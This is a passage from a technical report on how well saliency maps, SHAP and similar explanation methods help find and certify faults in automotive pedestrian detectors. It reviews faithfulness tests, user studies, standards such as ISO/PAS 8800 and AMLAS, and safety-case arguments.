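The detector mattered more than the explanation method. Guided Backpropagation, which failed on classifiers, received the maximum score on EfficientDet-D0. That network lacks the units where the method discards negative values, so the method computes something close to a plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, the maps showed a checkerboard pattern that persisted after randomisation. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each combination of detector and method, and again after changing the detector.

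The overall result is less clear. Padmanabhan and colleagues report in their results section that every method passes the weight test, and in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. Yet they describe the label test only for a version of SSD trained on images of marine debris. Because the study used 15 images and people judged the criteria by eye, it gives good reason to run the test but is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

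### Do the rankings agree?

*EIVE* directly compares explanation methods on street scenes. The table shows its results for Deformable-DETR, a transformer detector, on Cityscapes. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and VPS is a masking method that uses 50 regions per picture.

| Method | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Pointing game | Energy inside the box |
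|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.212 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.008 | 0.217 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| ODAM | 0.139 | 0.153 | 64.8% | 13.3% |
| D-RISE | 0.171 | 0.142 | 45.8% | 1.05% |
| VPS | 0.087 | 0.163 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| The study's own method, based on attention | 0.235 | 0.156 | 99.8% | 85.9% |

All four measures rank the two Grad-CAM methods near the bottom, so the evidence against using them on this detector is fairly consistent. The order at the top depends on the measure. Across the six methods, the rank correlation is 0.77 between insertion and deletion, but 0.03 between deletion and energy. For example, D-RISE ranks first on deletion and last on energy.

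D-RISE causes nearly all of this disagreement, since the correlation between deletion and energy is 0.80 for the other five methods. In all nine combinations of detector and dataset in *EIVE*, D-RISE came last on energy and among the best three on deletion. The likely reason is again the high base value of its maps. Because of it, most of a map's total lies in the background, which covers most of the picture. Deletion uses only the order of the pixels, so the base value has no effect on it. Subtracting the overall mean first might well change D-RISE's energy score.

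The attention-based method's result of 99.8 per cent in the pointing game may also overstate how faithful its maps are. Deformable-DETR gathers information from a few points that usually lie near the predicted box, so a map of those points will mostly fall inside the box whether or not they determined the detector's score. The method came third in the deletion test. The comparison also includes only objects that the detector found with confidence and IoU both above 0.5.

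Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. D-RISE scored 96.6 per cent in the pointing game in its original tests on COCO but 45.8 per cent here, with a different detector and different images. *Explaining What Machines See* collected published scores and concluded that differences in set-up prevented a precise and fair comparison.

Developers face the same difficulty with individual maps. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Data scientists mostly resolved these conflicts with rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. One of the study's measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If two maps share 40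 per cent of the pixels in their top tenths, the overlap is four times what would be expected by chance, but the maps still differ on most of the pixels they mark.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The Shapley calculations for a dark, occluded pedestrian gave different shares because they measured different things. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are faithful to the model, since related methods can share a fault, as Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ seem to here.

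### Explanations that someone has manipulated

So far, everyone involved has wanted the right answer. A supplier whose contract depends on a clean explanation may not. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited the fact that both methods query a model with artificial inputs. They trained a classifier to tell these inputs from real data and combined two models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

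Here f is a biased model that makes all the real decisions, and ψ is a harmless one that answers the artificial queries. In tests on crime and credit data, the decisions depended on a protected attribute such as race, while the explanations largely attributed them to irrelevant features. The deception worked better on LIME than on SHAP.

A supplier could also hide what a detector relies on. Pictures with blank patches are easy to recognise, so the supplier could send them to a network that relies on legs and send ordinary camera frames to one that relies on stripes. D-RISE builds its map from pictures with parts blanked out, so the map would describe the first network, which never processes frames from the road. Gradients offer no protection, because training can flatten them without removing the network's dependence on a feature. Researchers have also shown that small changes to a picture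 can alter the map while the prediction stays the same.

A supplier can also deceive an auditor more simply, by trying several methods, mask sizes and colour scales on hundreds of pictures and handing over the maps that look best. Honest engineers may select maps this way too if they regard an odd map as a failed run. An auditor should therefore choose the pictures and the method, and compute the maps on the software that goes into the car. The decisive tests are better run on inputs that the software can't distinguish from normal driving, such as staged recordings with and without a crossing.

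### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Even an honest, exact attribution may not answer the developer's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examined methods with two properties. They are complete, which means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − average output on the baseline inputs

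They are also linear, meaning that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks whose output can vary freely between the baseline and the input.

Suppose s is the brightness of the stripes, from 0 to 1, and two detectors add the following amounts to a pedestrian's score:

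- Detector A: 3s
- Detector B: 3s + 8s(1 − s)

The stripes add 3 to each detector's score at full brightness and 0 when they are absent, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of no stripes assigns them 3 in both cases. If the paint fades to s = 0.9, the stripes' contribution falls to 2.7 in detector A and rises to 3.42 in detector B. The attribution is correct for both detectors, but it can't show whether slightly worn paint will lower the score.

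Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general for questions about how a model responds when a feature changes, such as whether it relies on a spurious feature. For any rule that turns such attributions into a yes or no, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. More data or a more exact calculation of the Shapley values doesn't help, because the attribution doesn't contain the information needed to answer the question.

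The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed across a whole class of models. SHAP may still work well on a particular detector, but somebody has to show that by experiment. For a linear model, the attributions determine how the output changes. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, Grad-CAM or D-RISE, because their values don't add up in the required way, but this is no evidence that they are reliable. A developer who wants to know how faded paint affects the detector can still test this directly by fading the paint in a few hundred pictures and running the detector on them.

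### Checks before acting on a map

No single test is enough, and some combinations are redundant. For a developer who is about to change the crossing detector's training because of a saliency map, the evidence supports the following minimum:

1. Compute the map again with new random masks and on neighbouring frames in which the score barely changes. Ignore any patch that doesn't reappear.
2. Randomise all the detector's weights and compare the maps by signed rank correlation and by the overlap of their top tenths. Do this once for each combination of detector, method and explained output.
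3. Plant a cue that resembles the suspected one in a copy of the detector, confirm that the copy uses it, and check that the method finds it.
4. Run deletion and insertion on pictures from the intended roads, and compare the map with a random order and a coloured-in box at similar starting scores. If it can't beat them, it adds nothing that the box didn't already provide.
5. Erase the stripes from real scenes, make a control edit, and compare the detections.

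The second and third checks assess the method and can serve many investigations. The last check, the paired edit, tests the claim about the detector without relying on the map. The first two are enough for a team that uses maps only to decide which pictures to look at next. Before paying for new recordings or retraining the network, the team needs the paired edit, and if the edit contradicts the map, it should rely on the edit.

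## What developers and auditors learn from explanations

An engineer can misread a saliency map even when it is faithful to the crossing detector, for instance by assuming that the bright patch at a pedestrian's feet marks the shoes. To test whether explanations help people, researchers have to give them to only one of two groups and compare how many faults each group finds. Such experiments are rare in driving. Analysts in the SAFE user study identified the causes of clusters, and counterfactual images helped 13 of 20 people notice a planted fault in a right-turn classifier. Most other controlled studies used pictures of animals.

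### Predicting what a network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output for a new picture. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people with technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether an image classifier would report a cat in seven pictures and a horse in seven others. They first saw 12 similar training pictures with the network's outputs. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 pictures, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation.

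Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the pictures, six of them correctly, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 per cent. Participants didn't know this, but their lower score shows that they learned little from the maps.

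Participants also trusted the network too much, expecting it to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases when it was right in 42.9 per cent. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false detections and 36.7 per cent of its misses. A safety engineer needs to predict misses more reliably than correct detections. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare kinds of error, but they noticed that the maps for missed objects usually highlighted very little.

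*Sparks of Explainability* reports an experiment in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none.

When a heatmap is shown on a photograph, it is hard to tell what people learn from the heatmap and what they guess from the picture. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using artificial curves. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined the answer, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked where to look, but not whether to expect a peak or a valley. The 200 participants predicted the answers for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Because the study used no real network, Baer and colleagues could control how much of the marked region overlapped with the true one.

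| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, so explanations with an overlap of 70 per cent or less barely helped participants. The difference between the top two rows is inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, participants' scores fell into two clusters, one high and one near chance, and only about a quarter of participants could describe what decided the answer.

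A typical participant spent 12 minutes on the study, and an engineer who had learned to examine the curve inside the marked region would probably do much better. This suggests that once an explanation method is reasonably faithful, training its users may help more than improving the method. However, the overlap percentages don't correspond to any score from a deletion test, so a developer can't use them to decide when a map is good enough.

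### Rejecting a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and one of three kinds of gradient-based map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the networks had faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, random weights in the last layer, or a learned dependence on the background.

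Participants gave the network that relied on the background a median rating of 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with the third. Most noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Participants rejected the network trained with wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its answers were visibly wrong. Visible errors would not help them judge the crossing detector, because nearly all its answers on the supplier's test images are right.

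Everyone in that study saw maps, so it can't show whether people would have done worse without them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group that saw only the network's answers. They also told only some of the 200 participants about possible spurious cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median ratings, on the same scale, for a dog classifier that relied on a spurious cue and for one that didn't.

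| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants with the concept test rejected the faulty model. Among participants who didn't know about the cue, those given saliency maps or concept tests gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while the control group gave both models a 4. The influential training images didn't help to distinguish the models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for uninformed participants. That is fair for deciding whether to release a model, since a median of 3 isn't a rejection, but it may be too harsh for debugging, where doubt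 is useful if it leads someone to investigate.

### Why a known cue is easier to confirm

An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the stripes knows which pictures to open, which output to explain and where on the map to look. She can also choose "stripes" as the concept to test. An engineer without that suspicion has to make these choices without knowing what to look for, and several of them can hide the cue.

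A developer investigating a pedestrian detector that relies on crossing stripes will probably start with the pedestrians it missed. Most of them are away from crossings, so the saliency maps have no stripes to highlight. If she looks at successful detections instead, most of the maps will highlight stripes, but also asphalt, kerbs, shadows and shoes, without showing that the stripes are the problem.

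Concept tests have a different weakness: they cover only the concepts on the engineer's list. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that a detector depends on a concept. An engineer with one suspicion runs one test, but an engineer with none might try 40 concepts. If the detector depends on none of them and the tests are independent, she has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the detector relies on stripes and "stripes" is not on her list, she will also miss the real cue.

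Adebayo and colleagues examined the first of these problems without human participants. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, then compared their saliency maps with those of sound networks on pictures without the tag. For three of the four saliency methods, the maps differed, with a similarity (SSIM) of only 0.32 to 0.42. But this difference doesn't show which cue a network relies on, and two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much. Background blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it, because blur has no outline for a map to highlight.

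*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, which can show that an explanation contains information about the cue. However, a supplier with a single detector has no version without the cue to compare it with, and someone still has to work out what any difference means.

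### Confirmation bias

An engineer who knows the cue in advance runs the opposite risk, of seeing it whether or not the detector uses it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. For plain gradients on dog pictures, the similarity was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not. An engineer looking for the tag would have found it in both. The measure may exaggerate the problem, since maps that are dark almost everywhere tend to resemble one another. On hand X-rays, the similarity was higher for the network that relied on the tag, at 0.65 compared with 0.56.

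The researchers decided which networks were faulty by adding the cue to pictures without it and checking whether each network's answer changed. They did not rely on maps for this decision.

Saliency maps also influence which causes people consider. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. With maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they mentioned were ones a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or outlines. Without maps, the share was 54.6 per cent, and participants mentioned background and colour more often. If a pedestrian detector fails because of low contrast, a saliency map could therefore draw the engineer's attention away from the cause.

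Zhao and colleagues found that the way software displays a saliency map also affects whether people think it matches an object in the picture. They compared plain masks, contour lines and heatmaps showing the same kind of saliency data. People were also more likely to accept maps with nearly all-or-nothing values, which look clear-cut but aren't necessarily more accurate. A team should therefore choose the colour scale and threshold before anyone looks at the results.

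A blind test can show whether an engineer is reading a map or confirming a suspicion. The developer trains a second detector on balanced data and uses paired edits to check that it doesn't rely on stripes. For each of 20 pictures, a coin toss decides which detector's map the engineer sees, and she says which detector produced it. Guessing would give 15 or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time. If she does no better than guessing, her reading of the original map is not evidence that the first detector relies on stripes.

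### Tools that people like

Recent work on driving and debugging tools often measures which explanations people prefer instead of whether the explanations help them find faults. *UniDrive* (2026) presents a model that describes risks in driving scenes. In its study of 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32, participants clearly preferred the model's explanations and considered them more reliable and useful. The drivers judged the explanations as readers, so their preference can't show whether a developer could use them to find a fault.

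*HiBug2* tested a task closer to development work. Four machine-learning practitioners used the tool and its predecessor to look for groups of errors in a classifier of bear species. All four preferred the new tool on all four criteria, including its value for debugging. The number of error groups each person found, and how long it took, would have been more informative than these preferences.

Baer and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust such ratings. Participants' opinions of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In practice, nobody knows in advance how correct an explanation is, so users may be satisfied with one without having learned anything from it.

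*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) measured how well non-experts could judge whether a classifier's predictions were right or wrong. Those shown similar examples chosen by the study's own method did better than those given the other type of explanation (p = 0.008 for the interaction). The comparison is between two types of explanation, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having none.

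Written explanations make a tool easier to use, but they also make people more likely to believe its mistakes. *VISLIX* (2025) groups a car detector's false and missed detections and has a GPT model describe the likely cause for each group. Because individual descriptions can be inconsistent or invented, the tool filters them before writing the summary. An engineer who sees only the summary can't tell how much the descriptions disagreed, so she should also look at the underlying images.

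*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a shared collection of misleading datasets and deliberately faulty models, and warned that results from current evaluations might not carry over to real work. For automotive tools, such a collection could include a pedestrian detector that relies on the presence of crossings, one trained on data in which children are mislabelled, and one with no known fault. Without the third detector, people who report a fault in every model would get a perfect score.

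### What AITHENA built

*D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) describes the perception work of AITHENA, an EU-funded project on explainable AI for automated driving. Some of the report's authors work for Valeo, Siemens and Infineon, so it partly represents the suppliers' own view.

The University of Wuppertal extended D-RISE from single images to PETR, a detector that combines images from several cameras. In an online demonstrator, users can draw objects into a scene or hide parts of it and see how the predictions change. This lets a developer test a suspected cause immediately, although a drawn object is a crude edit. The demonstrator was slow because it ran without a graphics processor.

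Researchers at RWTH Aachen University developed saliency maps for a transformer that fuses camera and lidar data. The maps use the network's attention weights and estimate how much each camera contributed to a detection. They report that the maps did well in deletion tests on camera and lidar data and were much faster to compute than gradient-based ones.

These are improvements for teams whose vehicles have many sensors. But the tests evaluate only the maps, so they can't show whether engineers find faults sooner with them. The report lists other limits, including that saliency maps don't reveal the network's full decision process. It also lists as a weakness that the D-RISE maps are influenced by background that may or may not matter to the prediction, although this influence could be a sign of a spurious cue.

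### Interviews with 15 experts

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, most of them at Fraunhofer institutes, interviewed 15 experts in AI and certification from January to March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). They recruited the experts through their own networks. The experts all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and their work was not limited to cars. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similar people would have added little. That may be true, but the sample probably lacks engineers who tried explanation methods once and gave up.

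The interviewees had used explanation methods successfully to find errors in existing models, check whether a model under development behaved plausibly, and understand their data better. They also described projects that failed, sometimes because the intended users could not understand the explanations or the experts had no time to study them. In other cases, nobody knew enough about AI or the subject to check whether a correlation was real. Some methods were unstable and gave results the team could not reproduce.

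Cost and convenience also determined what people used. Many interviewees did not think explanations were worth the expense, especially when an outside client was paying for the model. SHAP was popular because it is free and easy to run, although the interviewees knew its weaknesses. Three interviewees complained that researchers rarely consider how much time and mental effort an explanation takes. A doctor, for example, usually wants an explanation only in particular cases, and the same is probably true of an engineer who has to review 200 cases where the model missed a pedestrian before a release.

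The interviewees disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, either because other requirements such as performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can't be reliable and complete enough. Others, including many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects early should be part of it, alongside testing, formal verification and human inspectors.

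The two positions can be reconciled. An engineer who finds a fault through an explanation can reproduce the fault without it, so the method's reliability no longer matters. But when an explanation shows no fault, the conclusion depends entirely on the method. The second position has good evidence for using explanations to find defects, and the first is right to doubt them as assurance that none remain.

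### Documents that nobody checks

The veoPipe project ran into the same disagreement in car development. Brajovic and Huber, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, worked with Huber Automotive and the consultancy ROI-EFESO on a way to document AI development. They evaluated it on three automotive applications, and the project's test vehicle was used for pedestrian tracking. Developers fill in four cards:

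- Use case: the intended application and its risks.
- Data: how the team collected, labelled and processed the data.
- Model development: the choice of model, training, testing and explainability.
- Operation: monitoring, the model's degree of autonomy, attacks and data protection.

The industry partners had tried explanation methods and found them too unreliable for practical use. They thought the methods could at best help find errors, but not show that an application was safe. The certification bodies found it hard to set specific requirements in such a fast-moving field. They advised companies to show that they had recognised the problem, for example by applying LIME or SHAP. Brajovic and Huber also co-wrote the interview study, so the similar findings are not fully independent.

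The certifiers' advice, though understandable, rewards a company for running a method even if no one learns from the result. A supplier that never recorded whether pedestrians were on crossings could still attach a SHAP chart to the crossing detector's model development card, and the chart would not reveal the main fault, which is that this information was never recorded.

Two of the Fraunhofer interviewees worried that auditors currently assume a manufacturer's evidence is correct, with no process for checking it, and check only whether it meets the requirements of a standard. An explanation method can produce false evidence even if everyone is honest, and Fresz and colleagues ask who should then be responsible. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct, and auditors would need detailed knowledge of the methods to check them.

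More documentation does not solve this problem. AITHENA also uses model cards, but Aranjuelo and colleagues acknowledge that the developers fill them in themselves and that intellectual property rules can limit what they disclose.

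## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a safety case as a statement about a system that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the reasoning that links the two. The strength of a saliency map as evidence depends on the claim. Maps from the invented crossing detector can support the claim that engineers looked for spurious cues, but they only weakly support the claim that no such cues remain.

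### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but can't handle a situation. The crossing detector falls under ISO 21448, because when it misses a woman beside a parked van, no part has failed and no line of code is wrong. Developers therefore have to search for triggering conditions, including ones nobody knows about yet. Safety standards describe the results a developer has to achieve but don't prescribe methods, as Priyadershi and three NVIDIA colleagues point out in *Output Type Before Quality*, so a developer can meet them without a saliency map or a SHAP chart.

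ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. Clause 13 requires a safety analysis that identifies the AI system's errors, faults and functional insufficiencies, and Clause 6.7.1 describes how these cause one another. The crossing detector, for example, relies on stripes (a functional insufficiency). When a person is away from a crossing (the triggering condition), the detector misses the box (an AI error), and the error passes through the system until the car fails to brake. An explanation method is most useful for finding the insufficiency, because that is the only step hidden inside the network.

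Explainability appears in Annex D as a safety-related property of AI systems. The main text also lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis as techniques, but listing them doesn't make them mandatory. Annexes F and G, which bear on monitoring and incident investigation, are informative, meaning they give guidance but add no requirements.

Borg and colleagues followed the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) for SMIRK. AMLAS uses "shall" only for required elements and puts advice in notes and examples. Developers must always set requirements for the model's performance and robustness, and carry out at least one verification activity for each. Interpretability appears only in the notes and in one optional branch of the argument. Hawkins and colleagues call it a soft constraint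 that may be crucial to whether people accept a system. A developer who makes it a safety requirement has to link it clearly to a safety outcome, and may then need experts to evaluate the explanations.

The pedestrian examples in AMLAS show why the wording of a requirement matters. One requires a detector to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 m away. A later one requires an accuracy of at least 0.93 for detecting people in a defined area. The crossing detector would meet both because it finds 99 per cent of people on crossings, even though it misses three in ten people elsewhere.

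AMLAS offers protection against this. It requires developers to specify the balance of their data, and includes a note that data with equal numbers in each class can still be biased in other features. The supplier's data would fail a requirement to balance people on and off crossings, but someone has to think of writing that requirement first. A saliency map that highlights the stripes could give developers a reason to write it.

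### Laws on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must operate a safety management system and demonstrate that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for one of the two instruments, lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a comprehensive safety case, and monitoring after launch, but not explanations of a network's outputs.

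Explanations could still matter under these rules. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes the manufacturer's argument, and the auditor's ability to criticise it, more important. Draft guidance on the rules covers the safety case requirements, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it introduces no new obligations. The rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task, so they wouldn't cover the crossing detector in an emergency braking system that assists a human driver.

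The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI safety components that fall under the vehicle type-approval regulations from most of its direct duties (Article 2(2)). Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further type-approval rules. One of these requirements, in Article 13, is that the people who deploy a system can interpret its output. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only decisions about individuals by systems listed in Annex III, which does not include pedestrian detectors. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers should check the current wording of these articles.

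Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, argue that existing regulations on explainability are too general to specify what auditors, investigators or other groups need. They cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate an automated system after an incident, and that the vehicle should store key data from before, during and after an accident. This data may be more useful than a stored explanation such as a saliency map, which is limited to the question its designer chose in advance. With the camera frames and the exact software version, an investigator can erase an object such as a parked van from the frames and run the detector again to see whether its output changes.

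### A safety argument for the crossing detector

Suppose the supplier has retrained the crossing detector on more varied streets and wants to claim that it is good enough for an emergency brake. To meet the requirement, the detector must find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m, both on and off crossings. The table divides the argument into smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence that decides it | What explanations can contribute |
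|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the conditions that matter | Hazard analysis and expert review | Suspected conditions, such as the absence of a crossing |
| The data contain enough people in each condition | Counts by condition | Further conditions to count |
| The detector finds at least 93 per cent of people in each condition | Recall on independent test images | Nothing |
| Stripes hardly affect detection | Paired edits with a control edit | The reason for running this test |
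| No other spurious cue has a large effect | Tests in unfamiliar streets and a search for cues | Part of the search |
| The car copes when the detector misses someone for a few frames | Tests of the whole braking system | Kinds of miss to simulate |
| Investigators can find out why the detector missed someone | Tests of faithfulness and trials with investigators | The explanations are what the supplier is testing |

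The recall claim needs a performance test with enough people in the smaller group. If the detector finds 480 of 500 pedestrians away from crossings, its recall there is 96 per cent and the 95 per cent lower confidence bound is about 94 per cent, which supports the claim. If it finds 96 of 100, the recall is the same but the lower bound is only 91 per cent, so the supplier needs more test images, and saliency maps cannot replace them.

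If a map leads to one confirmed dependence on street lamps, the claim about other spurious cues is false, but maps that show nothing unusual do not prove it true. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) identifies where explanation methods can contribute to a safety argument, and similarly finds them valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

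A supplier who claims that investigators can understand a miss is making a claim about the explanations themselves. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument for such claims. It has three parts:

- Method: the explanation is of the right type and describes faithfully what the model does.
- Context: the right people get it at the right time and in the right setting.
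- Format: those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli treat faithfulness as a separate claim. They also suggest that a vehicle may need to provide explanations only after an incident, whereas a doctor may need one with every diagnosis. For the crossing detector, the supplier could therefore choose a slow masking method, as long as the car stores the frames. The supplier would have to show that the method passes faithfulness tests on missed pedestrians, and that investigators who did not build the detector can use the method to find planted faults.

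Ward and Habli's worked example is a medical system by DeepMind. One network converts an eye scain into a map of tissues, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. They argue that this makes the system's logic transparent to doctors, although neither network is readable. The argument is convincing because the second network receives only the map. It would fail for an end-to-end driving model that displays a map of nearby objects but also passes camera features to its planner, because the planner could rely on those features instead of the map.

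Safety cases for models that take spoken or written instructions need further claims. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator. Their two argument patterns cover rejecting dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian, and accepting safe ones. They divide both patterns by situation, including intersections, lane changes and overtaking. They list five functions for SimLingo, including commentary on the driving scene, but neither pattern includes an argument that the commentary gives the real reason for an action. A supplier that wants to use the commentary as evidence would have to add this claim and test it by editing the text.

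### The NVIDIA rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues built a scoring system on the idea that different claims need different evidence. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and assigned the criteria to seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, monitoring on the road and incident investigation. They then scored six classes of explanation method by the type of output each produces, regardless of the quality of any particular explanation. A method gets two points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, one if it partly does, and none if it can't.

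| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compare the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain from cause to effect, a measured size of effect, control for confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model scores 8 out of 8, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is

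(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

The gap is 50 per cent for data management and incident investigation, and zero or negative for the other four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30 per cent.

SHAP does badly because its output is a ranked list, which doesn't show causal links. For the crossing detector, the list might put "no crossing" first and "hidden legs" second, but it can't show whether the absence of a crossing causes the missed detections or merely tends to occur with hidden legs. Improving the calculation would change the ranking but not add causal links. Under the rubric, SHAP is therefore acceptable only for safety requirements and verification, where causal methods have no advantage. These stages have two criteria each, which matches the four that SHAP fully satisfies.

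Grad-CAM's output has even less structure. It highlights regions of a single image but doesn't identify a condition or compare scenes. Under the rubric, it is acceptable only for verification, where an engineer can inspect how the model responds to particular test images.

### Structural causal models

In the graph of a structural causal model, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an equation gives each variable's value based on the variables that point to it. Engineers can use the model to estimate an association, such as how often the crossing detector misses people who are away from crossings. They can also use it to estimate the effect of an intervention, such as how often the detector would miss people if someone removed the crossings, which is written as do(no crossing).

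The answers differ if something else goes with the absence of a crossing. Suppose hidden legs are the only such factor, with these invented figures:

| | On crossings | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People with hidden legs | 5% | 80% |
| Miss rate, legs visible | 0.5% | 6% |
| Miss rate, legs hidden | 10.5% | 36% |
| Overall miss rate | 1% | 30% |

To estimate the effect of an intervention, the model keeps the share of people with hidden legs the same in both cases:

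miss rate under do(c) = Σₕ P(h) · miss rate(c, h)

Here c is the presence or absence of a crossing and h is whether the legs are hidden. Since 95 per cent of the supplier's pedestrians are on crossings, 8.75 per cent of all pedestrians have hidden legs. Without crossings, the detector would miss 0.9125 · 6 + 0.0875 · 36 = 8.6 per cent of pedestrians. If everyone were on a crossing, it would miss 1.4 per cent. Removing the crossings therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 29-point difference, and the legs account for the rest.

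A safety engineer needs this kind of number to choose a repair, but its accuracy depends on the graph. If street lamps also help the detector and stand mainly beside crossings, the model attributes their effect to the stripes. A paired edit that erases only the stripes avoids this problem because the lamps stay in the picture.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

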